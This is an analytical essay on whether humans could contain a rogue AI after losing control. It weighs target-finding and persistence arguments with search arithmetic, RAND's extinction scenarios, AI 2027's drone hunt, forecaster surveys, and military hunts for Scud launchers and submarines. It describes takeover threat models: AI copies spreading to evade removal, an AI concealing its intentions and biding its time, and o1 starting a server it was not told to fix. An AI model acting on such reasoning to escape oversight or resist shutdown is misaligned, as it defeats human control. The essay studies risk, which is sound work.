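# Target-finding, persistence and whether an AI could be contained after a loss of control

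## The argument and the arithmetic of searching

In AI safety research, loss of control means that an AI system acts outside anyone's direction and people cannot easily regain control of it. Most work on the subject concerns how to prevent this by training systems to accept correction, testing them and limiting what they can access. A smaller, newer literature covers what people could still do afterwards. One pessimistic answer is that nobody could contain an AI that can find everything and never has to stop looking. Satellites, cameras, phones and intercepted messages already cover much of the world, and an AI that could process all of this data at once might locate people, weapons and supplies that no intelligence service can find today.

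In a common definition from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large international group of scientists, loss of control means that nobody any longer controls one or more general-purpose AI systems, and that regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible". The chapter covers active cases, in which a system works to undermine oversight, but not passive ones, in which people lose control by relying too heavily on AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both, and requires only that there be "no clear path to regaining control". This is a lower bar, because a path that is unclear at first may become clear later.

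Defining loss of control as irreversible assumes what the argument from searching is supposed to prove. The Safety Report's wording also covers cases where regaining control would be ruinous but possible, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases a planning scheme on the distinction between these cases and those where it is impossible. The argument from searching concerns a rogue AI, meaning one that is responsible for a loss of control and works against attempts to stop it. It claims that if such an AI is capable enough, regaining control is always impossible.

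Experts disagree about how likely this is. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at a level that would allow loss of control. That judgment is now dated, since by September Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* cited recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. An October review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), still found only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios, but recommended that regulators keep monitoring the component abilities.

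### The premises and where they come from

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A capable AI with access to the world's sensors can locate almost any human asset, meaning anything people would need in order to survive or resist.
2. It can persist, resuming its campaign after each setback for as many years as that takes.
3. Nobody can contain an adversary that can do both.

So once people lose control of such an AI, they cannot contain it.

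The best-known texts on AI takeover each contain part of this argument, though most of them argue mainly for something else.

Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on the blog Cold Takes in June 2022, argues that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly confine everyone if there were enough of them, even if none were superintelligent, meaning far beyond the best humans at nearly everything. Suppose that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 computing operations and running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computers that trained it could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 5% of the world's working-age population, before the copies earn any money to rent more computers.

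Karnofsky answers the objection that people could unplug the servers by saying that the AIs would acquire one or more "headquarters". These would be property safe from shutdown, which human allies might hold on their behalf, perhaps underground or split over many sites. The essay never claims that AIs could find every human asset. If anything it leans the other way, because it assumes that buildings full of computers, drawing power and taking deliveries, can stay hidden from governments for long enough to matter. The target-finding premise assumes that a few people in a cellar cannot hide from an AI. Both assumptions could be true if the AI searches far better than governments and their own AI tools do, but the argument then depends on that gap in skill, which somebody has to defend.

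Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make a stronger claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue that present training methods would give a superhuman AI strange goals, that it would pursue them very persistently, and that humanity would lose the resulting conflict. They think it is easy to predict that the AI would win but hard to predict how. They compare it to the chess program Stockfish, which one can be sure will beat a human without being able to predict a single move. As a small piece of evidence for persistence, they describe a hacking exercise in which the organisers had forgotten to start one of the servers. Nobody had told OpenAI's o1 model to fix the fault, but it found a way to start the server and finished the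 task.

The book's case does not rest on target-finding, because the method an AI would use is hard to predict. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* describes the book's illustrative story as involving a contagious and seemingly mild virus, which could spread without the AI having to locate anyone. On the book's website, *Can we just pull the plug?* argues that a smart AI would bide its time, and that by the time its operators noticed an escape, copies of it could be running on computers that people would not turn off. The website's *Resources for Chapter 6* calls trying to counter or contain a superintelligence "a dicey affair", which is much weaker than calling it impossible and weaker than the book's title suggests.

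MIRI's 2025 essay *The Problem* gives the fullest statement of the persistence premise. The essay argues that long, difficult tasks repeatedly present obstacles, so any system that completes them reliably must be disposed to find ways around obstacles and carry on. On this reasoning, people trying to shut the system down are another obstacle. This is a reason to expect a system to persist towards an outcome, which is somewhat different from a campaign against a list of targets. A system could pursue its goal relentlessly and still leave a remote island alone because nothing there was in its way.

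The plainest statement about target-finding is half a sentence in AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025. In its darker ending, an AI releases biological weapons in mid-2030, most people die within hours, and drones "mop up" the few survivors, such as preppers in bunkers and sailors on submarines. AI 2027 does not describe how the drones find them. By then the AI also runs a robot economy that has spread over large parts of the land and ocean, so the search begins after the war is effectively over. Earlier in the scenario, in 2027, the AI holds back from an open coup because people could probably still shut it down.

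### What containment can mean

The older literature mostly used "containment" to mean keeping an AI confined. The Spectator recounts a 2002 experiment by Yudkowsky in which a person playing a confined AI had two hours of online chat to persuade a human gatekeeper to release it. At least two gatekeepers did. MIRI grants that an AI buried deep underground, with no network connection or human contact, would be harmless, but says nobody will build one that way because it would also be useless.

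After a loss of control, containment means halting the AI. Gruetzemacher gives the most careful definition, in which containment stops the incident by cutting off the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity the AI depends on. The AI may survive, provided it can no longer operate freely. Removing it is a separate, later task.

People also use "containing a threat" to mean protecting those it threatens. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued that air filtering, ultraviolet disinfection and fast detection of new viruses would all make the AI's "clean victory" much less realistic. None of these measures acts on the AI itself. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* objected that in the scenario all such defences would come from AIs already allied with one another, which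 could build them badly. That seems right about the scenario, but the objection is weaker against an air filter that someone installs beforehand.

Distinguishing these meanings reveals a gap in the argument. The target-finding premise is about things that belong to people, but the conclusion is about things that belong to the AI, such as its copies, chips and power supply. An army that knows the position of every enemy unit can still lose its own fuel depot. The conclusion follows only with a further premise, roughly that an AI that can locate the assets people would use against its machines can also disable enough of them, soon enough, to keep those machines running. This premise is demanding because the AI has to find the particular engineers, switches and command posts that matter before anyone uses them, and it needs some physical means of acting on what it has found.

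Writers on takeover mostly describe ways to protect the machines that don't involve searching for targets. Karnofsky suggests deterrence, with a headquarters dangerous enough that people hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. The LessWrong post *Un-unpluggability* lists dependence, imperceptibility and robustness among the things that make a system hard to switch off, and notes that these describe a system's place in society and are not tied to its capability. A hospital network that cannot run without an AI is hard to unplug even if the AI has never looked for anybody. So either the target-finding premise or the conclusion could be true while the other is false.

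### What a long search does

How much can persistence add to a search? Suppose that on any given day a searcher has probability p of finding a certain hideout, and that each day is a fresh try. The hideout gets through one day with probability 1 − p and through n days with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the searcher has found it by day n is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the daily chance p of finding a fixed hideout is 1%, the chance that it stays hidden for a year is 0.99^365, or about 0.026, so the searcher finds it within the year with probability 97%. The persistence premise is strong because small daily risks compound in this way, even if the searcher is not superintelligent.

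Suppose people are hiding in 1,000 such hideouts, with nothing to connect them. Each hideout still has a 97% chance of being found within the year, but about 25 remain at the end of it. Although the searcher can find almost any given hideout, its chance of finding all 1,000 is less than one in a hundred billion.

Everything depends on p, which nobody knows:

| Chance of discovery per day | One hideout found within a year | Left of 1,000 after one year | Left of 1,000 after three years |
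|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4% | 964 | 896 |
| 0.1% | 31% | 694 | 334 |
| 1% | 97% | 25 | usually none |
| 5% | over 99.99% | none | none |

The last column shows that dispersal alone only delays discovery. With 1% of hideouts found each day, the chance that none of the 25 survivors is left three years into the search is about 98%. But if people replace lost hideouts by setting up just one new one a day, the number in use settles at around 100, where daily losses and additions balance, and stays there however long the search goes on.

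The formula also treats all hideouts as equally easy to find, but they differ. Suppose 500 have a 1.9% daily risk of discovery and another 500 have a 0.1% risk. The average is still 1%, but after a year about 347 remain instead of 25, almost all of them from the well-hidden half. A searcher who extrapolates from early successes will badly overestimate later ones. But a real searcher also keeps records and rules out places already checked, which works better than starting afresh each day unless the people in hiding move.

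Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) is an early source of the belief that p would be high. Yudkowsky argues that much smarter systems would need much less evidence than humans do, up to a theoretical limit where one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question, eliminates at most half of the possibilities. Even within that limit, 28 well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one of the Earth's 150 million square kilometres of land. But some sensor has to have collected those answers. Intelligence raises p by getting more out of the data, but it cannot recover information that a hiding place, such as a quiet cellar, never gave off.

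The assumption most likely to fail is that the hideouts have nothing in common. Suppose that all 1,000 groups bought the same model of radio, or that one courier knows every address, and that there is a 5% chance the searcher discovers this within the year and finds every group. The average number of survivors falls only from about 25 to about 24, but the chance of losing everyone rises from under one in a hundred billion to 5%. The number of ways to find all the groups at once therefore matters more than the average number of survivors or the number of hideouts.

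The same caution applies on the other side, to MIRI's argument that a superintelligence could prepare many takeover attempts simultaneously and would need only one to work. Ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. But if a single obstacle blocks all ten, for example because every plan needs robots and there are none, making more attempts doesn't raise the chance of success.

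### False alarms

An AI searching for targets must also avoid mistaking other things for them. Suppose it scans the same 150 million cells for 1,000 real targets, using a detector that is very good by most standards. The detector picks up 90% of the real targets and raises a false alarm in only one of every 10,000 empty cells. It will flag 900 real targets and about 15,000 empty cells. Only about 6% of its alarms will be real, almost entirely because the targets are so rare.

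I think this gives less protection than it first appears to against an adversary with many sensors.

 

If a second sensor with the same error rates checks every alarm, and its errors are independent of the first's, about 810 real targets and one or two false ones remain. The check fails when the same thing fools both sensors, as a good decoy is meant to. An AI that did not care whom it hurt might skip the check and strike all 15,900 flagged cells, though it would still miss the 100 targets that were never flagged. False alarms protect people only if striking them would use up weapons or time the searcher needs, or would expose it.

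People hunting an AI face the same choice. Gruetzemacher does not assume they could tell which machines a rogue AI was using, and thinks they might have to disrupt infrastructure indiscriminately, which would seriously harm everyone who depends on it.

### Removing every copy

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run it. Suppose a rogue AI has left 10,000 copies around the world and people search for them. Even if they had a 99% chance of removing each copy, which would be a remarkable achievement, about 100 would survive. For a 95% chance of removing every copy, their chance of missing each one could be no higher than about 1 in 200,000.

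Repeated passes of the operation are unlikely to be independent, because whatever survived the first is probably somewhere the method does not reach, such as a disconnected drive or a country that refuses to take part. If the passes were independent, a second would leave one copy on average, and a third would probably leave none. The survivors can also multiply. If 100 copies double every week, there will be 10,000 again in under seven weeks.

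Two things help the people removing the copies. Copies of one model are virtually identical, so they may well share a feature that gives them away, and a copy needs substantial computing power to do anything, which is harder to hide than a file. If 100 files survive, eradication (the removal of every working or restorable copy) has failed, but containment may not have, because the harm stops if none of those copies can get the chips and electricity to run.

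The AI remains stopped for as long as the restrictions hold. Gruetzemacher warns that dormant copies could return once people relax the restrictions, and that keeping the restrictions indefinitely would work but be extremely costly. Keeping a dormant copy in storage carries no such cost.

Persistence therefore helps whichever side needs only one survivor. A rogue AI has this advantage if a single intact copy can find enough computers to start again. People have it for a few assets, such as a submarine with enough missiles to deter an attack. But one person cannot rebuild a population, and researchers at RAND have studied whether an AI could hunt down the last groups of people who might.

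## Whether an AI could hunt down the last survivors

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, was published by RAND in May 2025. It tests the dispersal argument, which holds that people live in too many places for anything to kill all of them. On this view, humanity can survive without winning a fight or hiding especially well, as long as someone is out of reach. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer gives the team's hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", which a single scenario that held up would refute. The hypothesis rests on humans being too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed.

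The team asked only whether an AI could kill every last person, not whether it would try. A collapse that left a few thousand people on scattered islands would count as survival. This makes the hypothesis much easier to defend than the claim that people would survive an AI takeover in a condition they could accept. It also makes the study useful for examining target-finding, since the last people alive would presumably be the hardest to find or reach.

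### Three scenarios

RAND's first scenario was nuclear war. Nine countries hold more than 12,000 warheads. If these were spread evenly over the Earth's land, there would be one for every 12,500 square kilometres, an area somewhat larger than Jamaica. Vermeer's team concluded that even if an AI launched all of them, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave some people alive. There are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. The report, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (2025), found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction".

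The team was less sure about engineered diseases. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team also thought that a deliberate design could probably get close to 100% lethality, so human survival would depend on some people never catching the disease. Even if it killed everyone it infected, about 800,000 people would survive if one person in 10,000 lived in a community that shut itself off in time. Vermeer expects communities to isolate themselves once they see what is happening, and calls this the key limitation of the scenario.

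After the pandemic, an AI bent on extinction would therefore have to find the isolated communities and kill the people in them by some other means, which RAND calls follow-up action. If the 800,000 survivors lived in groups of 200, there would be 4,000 groups. An AI that wanted fewer than 4,000 people left would have to find more than 99.5% of the groups, missing fewer than 20. It might also have to keep looking for years, since a group that gave no sign of itself at first might do so later, when it ran short of fuel or medicine. However, 20 villages that never met would not form a single population of 4,000, and each could die out after a bad harvest without the AI doing anything further. RAND could not determine whether the pathogen scenario was a likely extinction risk, and could not rule it out.

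The third scenario was malicious geoengineering, meaning the mass production of gases that warm the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide. In Vermeer's view, ordinary climate change would not cause extinction because people would move, if necessary to the poles, but enough of the stronger gases would leave them nowhere to go. According to The Sociable, RAND's authors called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but added that it was unclear what an AI would contribute.

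The scenario that came closest to refuting the hypothesis involves no hunting, because everyone shares one atmosphere and spreading out does not protect people from a danger that reaches every place at once. People would be the ones searching, since an AI would have to keep large chemical works hidden from human inspectors for as long as production took. The argument that a superhuman searcher must win is therefore little help in predicting who would succeed.

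RAND makes two further concessions. Somebody trying to end humanity might combine several methods, in which case no single one would need to be as deadly. A small surviving population would also be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people were left to recover. Both points weaken the assumption that a few thousand survivors are enough.

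### What an AI would need

RAND's authors name four things without which, they conclude, an AI's attempt at extinction would fail. In The Sociable's summary they are:

1. the objective of causing human extinction;
2. the ability to integrate with key "cyber-physical systems", meaning computers that operate machinery, such as chemical plants or weapons;
3. the capacity to keep itself running once nobody is left to maintain it;
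4. enough skill at persuasion or deception to win people's help and escape their notice.

Vermeer considers it plausible that somebody could build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. The list does not include finding people, although the pathogen scenario cannot end in extinction without it. The closest thing to persistence is the third item, which concerns upkeep more than determination. An AI willing to search for fifty years could still stop in the first week because nobody was left to run the power stations. The RAND report says that once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

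An AI that killed most people before robots could replace them would destroy its means of finding the rest. It would have to build the robots first, a long and conspicuous project, while people were still alive to notice and object.

### The drones in AI 2027

In the darker ending of AI 2027, the AI builds up industry and political control before it attacks. Special economic zones produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028, and both superpowers field swarms of insect-sized and bird-sized drones in 2029. By 2030 the AI has solar panels and factories across the prairies and icecaps, and governments and media are so thoroughly captured that nobody organises any resistance. It then releases the diseases and sends drones after the survivors.

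There would seem to be enough drones for such a hunt. Even if output never rose above a million robots a month, the zones would have built about 18 million by mid-2030. If a million of these were search drones, each able to search a strip of ground 100 metres wide and 100 kilometres long every day, they would cover 10 million square kilometres a day, and all the land on Earth in 15 days.

Detecting people would be a harder problem for the drones. A sweep like this might well spot anyone who lit a fire, drove a vehicle or worked a field, which includes most people who have to feed themselves. But a sealed bunker with stored food might look like the hillside around it. If so, searching that hillside 24 times a year would add very little, because whatever hid the bunker on the first pass would hide it on the others. The scenario's survivors are in bunkers and on submarines, where a drone's camera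 is least likely to see them.

The search would also need electricity. A drone that can fly 10 kilometres on a charge has to recharge ten times a day to cover its strip, and needs a charging point within a few kilometres of where it is working. Solar panels would help on the prairies, but would be less useful over mountain ranges, rainforest or open sea unless larger machines carried the small drones there. If the power failed completely, the search would end within a day or so.

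A shortage of spare parts would hardly affect a hunt that finished in a few months, but it would ruin one that had to last for years, as a hunt for the best-hidden survivors would. If 1% of the million drones broke down every day and nothing replaced them, half would be gone after 69 days and only about 26,000 would remain after a year. Before they wore out, they could have covered the world's land more than six times.

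RAND and *AI 2027* therefore disagree less than they first appear to. RAND's remark about infrastructure concerns what AI depends on now, whereas *AI 2027* describes an AI that has already built an economy without people in it. With such an economy and no opposition, an AI could plausibly use drones to kill most of the people who survived the diseases. Most of the difficulty lies in the earlier years, when the AI has to build all this with human permission.

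Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* disputes this part of the story. He argues that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors and filters by then. He concedes that his arguments about disease do not cover mosquito-sized killer drones, but he thinks that the drones could not deliver a sudden, complete victory and that it is easier to see how similar machines could defend against them.

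Buterin says this depends on three preconditions. Local authorities that the AI does not control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to hack all of their defences at once, and it must not control public information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. None of these holds in *AI 2027*. Where they do hold, the defence could be worth having even if it would not save everybody. An AI that is already powerful has a lot to lose, so a high chance of even partial failure could deter it from attacking. Deterrence is probably the best use of dispersal, since it protects people before any search begins, but it works only while the survivors or their allies could still do the AI serious harm.

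### Control first, extinction later

An AI that could not find submarines or bunkers might wait, since submarines need to take on food after a few months and a bunker's stores run out eventually. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), a reply to RAND by the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on such risks, centres on this possibility. The Observatory mainly objects that RAND calculated how hard it would be to kill everyone directly, which conquerors seldom do. It argues that they instead take control by showing enough strength and disabling enough of the opponent's ability to resist, and that whoever is in control can then bring about extinction by any method and over any length of time.

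The Observatory's example is the Dutch surrender of 1940, when a country of 9 million gave up after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people. About one death per 8,000 inhabitants, or 0.01% of the population, was enough. At the same rate, the whole world would surrender after roughly a million deaths. By contrast, RAND's hypothetical pathogen kills all but about 0.01% of humanity.

The comparison shows that the two thresholds can be very far apart, but the Dutch ratio should not be taken as an estimate. The Netherlands was already losing a ground war to an army on its territory, and most of the Dutch could expect to live under occupation. People who believed that surrender meant death would have much less reason to stop fighting, so an AI would have to conceal its intentions, which requires the fourth of RAND's capabilities. The deaths at Rotterdam were also enough only to take control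 of the Netherlands, not to keep it, since the Dutch government carried on the war from London and Allied armies had freed the country by 1945. An AI that took over the whole world would have an advantage here, because there would be no unoccupied country from which to organise a liberation.

An occupier also needs people on the spot to enforce its orders. The Observatory suggests that an AI could manipulate people's beliefs through the media so that they would not resist, or steal money and hire the people it needed. In the discussion below the reply, a defender of the argument adds that a controlling AI could make one part of the population kill another, as happened in past genocides with simple technology. The defender also says there would be "no hurry", because people would probably never regain control once they had lost it, and the AI would have billions of years to carry out its plan.

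If that is right, it removes most of the protection that dispersal gives. A remote valley is a good refuge from a war or an epidemic because those eventually end. Against a power that stays, the small daily chances of discovery add up, and people in hiding have to come out for something sooner or later. An AI in control could also make the search much easier by registering everyone it already governed, so that anybody not on the register stood out.

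However, the claim that an AI would be in "no hurry" assumes that its control would last, which is what the argument from persistence was supposed to establish. If people under an AI's rule had even a 1% chance each year of regaining control, they would have a 63% chance of doing so within a century, and the AI would have good reason to hurry. The argument succeeds only if the yearly chance is close to zero, perhaps because the AI keeps getting stronger while people do not. That is possible, but it is a claim about the balance of power after a takeover, and neither Rotterdam nor a machine's ability to wait is evidence for it.

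Several readers defended RAND. One objected that the Observatory had changed the question, since RAND had deliberately considered only techniques that could cause extinction and had not tried to reassure anyone about lesser harms. Another wanted a concrete example of a strategy RAND had missed, and pointed out that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools. The Observatory had complained that RAND gave no reason why a future AI should confine itself to three familiar methods. Examining three methods cannot prove RAND's hypothesis that no extinction scenario can be described, though suggesting that an unnamed fourth might exist does not refute it.

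AISafety.info's *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* challenges the first item on RAND's list, the objective of causing extinction. It argues that a superintelligence in uncontested control of the world would not need to hunt anyone. Its industry could double repeatedly until it covered the Earth's surface with power plants and factories, heated the planet with waste heat, or took it apart for raw materials. People in remote places would die as a side effect, much as in RAND's geoengineering scenario, and dispersing across the planet would not save them. The page acknowledges that this depends on the AI having already won and caring about nothing that people value, and that people might survive if somebody stopped the AI partway or if it cared about them even slightly.

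Redwood Research works on keeping control of untrusted AI systems. Its *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* expects large fractions of humanity to die if misaligned AIs take over, but considers extinction unlikely. It argues that whether a takeover would have a 10% or a 90% chance of causing extinction should probably not change what anybody does now, because a takeover would be a disaster either way.

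RAND's findings are less relevant to containment than its conclusion suggests because it asked a narrower question, but they are still useful. Killing everyone quickly with existing weapons is hard, so a rogue AI that attacked early would face survivors and would also lose the workers who keep its machines running. This constrains an AI that has not yet replaced those workers. But the survival of 800,000 people does not show that they could stop the AI. Fishermen on a distant island might outlive a war against it without ever coming within a thousand kilometres of a data centre. To halt the AI, some survivors would need access to the infrastructure it runs on, and those people would be much easier to find than islanders because the AI knows where its own power stations are.

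### The forecasters' version

Forecasters made the dispersal argument three years before RAND did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and brought together experts on various dangers with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. In the tournament, extinction meant a world population below 5,000. The median estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction were as follows.

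| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Teams that gave low estimates often wrote that killing nearly everybody would be extremely difficult. One pointed out that 2 million people live in the Sahara and that about 10,000 people live in uncontacted tribes, which is twice the threshold. Others argued that an AI would have no reason to bother, just as people do not try to exterminate every raccoon, and that an AI fighting for control would have little to fear from villages in Papua New Guinea. This second argument is about motive, which RAND set aside. It may be the stronger of the two, but it does not rule out deaths from side effects such as waste heat, and it does not apply to people whom an AI has reason to fear.

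The forecasters also estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The superforecasters put this at 2.13% and the AI experts at 12%. Dividing the extinction estimates by these figures gives about 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. Dividing medians is crude, but the results suggest that the groups held fairly similar views on whether a catastrophe would go on to kill almost everyone, and differed much more on whether one would happen. For both groups, dispersal lowered the risk of extinction by a factor of perhaps four to six, which is far from making it negligible.

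A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply and completely would arrive by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The increase would fit with some of them thinking that the hardest part of causing extinction could be done given enough time.

All these estimates are dated, as the tournament's forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up in April and May 2023, in which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The two groups disagreed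 mainly about whether killing all living humans would remain difficult for an advanced AI, how soon AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, and how well society would respond.

Rosenberg and colleagues' definition of existential catastrophe addresses one weakness of RAND's. It includes any collapse that keeps the population below a million for at least a million years, so it would cover RAND's 800,000 survivors if they never recovered. The study's two groups also came much closer together when the question covered the next thousand years and included large falls in population or well-being. The worried group gave a 40% chance of at least one such outcome, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI could do lasting harm was about timing.

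The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a more recent survey, from May and June 2026. If AI progresses slowly until 2030, the median expert sees a 2% chance that it will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median estimate is 10%. The forecasters disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one became that large. The survey did not cover extinction, so it provides no newer estimate of how much protection dispersal would add.

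Vermeer's team doubted that such probabilities were much use for policy, and the doubt seems fair here. A forecaster's probability of extinction combines guesses about motives, timing and politics with a guess about how well a searcher can find people who are trying to stay hidden. Only the last of these has been tested, by armies looking for each other's weapons.

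## Finding hidden weapons: missile launchers and submarines

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, many of them from trucks that could come out of hiding, launch and hide again. A US-led coalition spent about six weeks hunting the trucks. Conditions favoured the coalition, which had satellites, commandos and control of the air. The trucks were about as long as a bus, and the country was mostly desert.

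According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*, allied aircraft flew 2,493 sorties (flights by one aircraft) against Scud targets, and their crews reported hitting about 100 mobile launchers. After the war, an official study called the Gulf War Air Power Survey concluded that most and possibly all of the 100 were decoys, other vehicles or objects that resembled Scuds. The US Department of Defense later repeated this finding.

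Teams on the ground seem to have done better. Air & Space Forces Magazine cites a general who said that commandos found nine launchers under a bridge on the road from Baghdad to Amman, and that others uncovered preparations for a last barrage of up to 29 missiles.

The Iraqis used simple methods to hide their launchers. SOF News' *Desert Storm* explains that the launchers gave off too little electronic signal to be located, and that crews camouflaged them, often moved them at night, and left quickly after firing. Sophisticated decoys drew aircraft elsewhere. Coalition commanders also started late, turning to the mobile launchers only four days into the air campaign, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*.

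Even so, Iraq's Scud launches fell from about five a day in the first ten days of the war to one a day in the last 33. The US Department of Defense (1996) credits this fall to the intensity of the hunt. If that is right, the hunt worked even though it found few launchers, because crews who expect aircraft overhead spend more time hiding and less time firing. Iraq may also have been saving missiles, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to the hunt. Iraq was still firing on 25 February, more than five weeks into the war, when a Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran and killed 28 American soldiers.

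### From sighting to strike

An attacker has to detect an object, identify it, track it until a weapon can reach it, strike it and check the result. If each step works 90% of the time, the whole sequence works 59% of the time. With ten launchers, the chance of destroying all of them at the first attempt is about 0.5%. In 1991 the pilots often failed to identify targets correctly and then misjudged the results of their strikes. A commander who believed their reports might have called off the search while the real launchers were still in use.

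Speed matters as much as accuracy. A launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within a circle of about 5,000 square kilometres an hour after a satellite spots it. After 15 minutes the circle covers only about 300 square kilometres, so cutting the delay to a quarter cuts the area to a sixteenth. (Roads and terrain make the real area smaller in both cases.)

Automated image analysis shortens the first steps because software can process pictures as they arrive instead of leaving them in a queue for human analysts. The US military's Project Maven has used image recognition for this since 2017, and NATO bought a system descended from it in 2025. Radar satellites help with detection and tracking because they can see at night and through cloud. Neither technology shortens the time an aircraft or missile takes to reach its target, and software may also misidentify a decoy that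 fools a person.

### More satellites, shorter gaps

*The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, is the best-known argument that hiding weapons is becoming harder. "Counterforce" means attacking an enemy's weapons, especially nuclear ones, before the enemy can use them. Countries have protected their nuclear weapons by hardening them, concealing them and having many of them. Lieber and Press argue that technology is making hardening and concealment less effective, and that arms reductions have left fewer weapons for an attacker to destroy.

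The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, which summarizes its authors' own research, puts the chance that a warhead from an American submarine would destroy a hardened missile silo at about 9% in 1985 and about 90% now. One warhead aimed at each of 200 silos would have left about 182 intact in 1985 and would leave about 20 today. With two warheads per silo, assuming they fail independently, the number of surviving silos falls from about 166 to two. Nobody has to search for a silo, so these figures cover only what happens to a target after it has been found.

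For mobile launchers, the important quantity is the revisit time, which is the gap between one satellite pass over a place and the next. Suppose a launcher spends one hour a day on the road, at a random time, and is otherwise under cover. If a satellite passes once a day, it has a 1 in 24 chance of catching the launcher in the open each day, and a 26% chance of doing so at least once in a week. If satellites pass every three hours, the daily chance rises to one in three and the weekly chance to 94%, and if they pass every hour, they catch every journey.

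This assumes that the launcher's crew doesn't know when satellites will pass overhead, but it could work this out. Arms Control Wonk's *SinpoSatBot Post Mortem* describes how its author simulated the orbits of imaging satellites from publicly available lists. A crew with a timetable made this way could make every journey between passes, and would then be no easier to find with passes every three hours than with passes once a day. The timetable would stop helping once the gaps between passes became shorter than the journey. Mobility might therefore protect launchers well for years and then suddenly lose much of its value.

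The gaps between satellite passes have narrowed a great deal. One of the best commercial imaging satellites of 2014 cost nearly $600 million and could return to the same place only about once a day. By 2025, optical, radar and radio-listening satellites together revisited most areas of the ocean every few hours or more often, according to Stefanick's *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025). Arms Control Wonk thinks North Korea would find it hard to hide an entire missile test from so many satellites, though a test is a large operation at a known site. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) found a growing ability to attack nuclear forces "even though they are mobile".

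Lieber and Press grant that finding mobile forces remains a major challenge despite this trend. They expect the most powerful countries to keep arsenals that can survive, but weaker countries to struggle to do so. People resisting a rogue AI would probably resemble the weaker countries, with few launchers, few places to hide them and little ability to shoot down whatever was looking for them.

These weapons might not get the chance to hide. Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that in peacetime most of a country's nuclear weapons sit in known places, including the garrisons of its mobile launchers. A surprise attacker would therefore only have to search for a handful of submarines at sea, although it would also have to strike everything else before anyone could respond. An AI that attacked without warning would gain more from this than from better satellites,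 but one that took months to take over would give people time to disperse their weapons.

### How submarines give themselves away

A submarine that carries nuclear missiles is about 170 metres long and made of thousands of tonnes of steel. A satellite can see it on the surface or in port. Once it is deep and moving slowly, the water blocks or weakens almost every signal a searcher could use to find it.

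Stefanick, a specialist in undersea warfare, reviews the possible methods. The passive sonar ranges below come from a study by Chinese naval researchers, who estimated how well American equipment could hear Chinese submarines near Japan's Miyako Strait.

| Method | Approximate range | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Passive sonar (listening) | 1–6 km with a towed array and 5–63 km with a large seabed array, for a slow submarine | Modern submarines are quiet and the sea is noisy |
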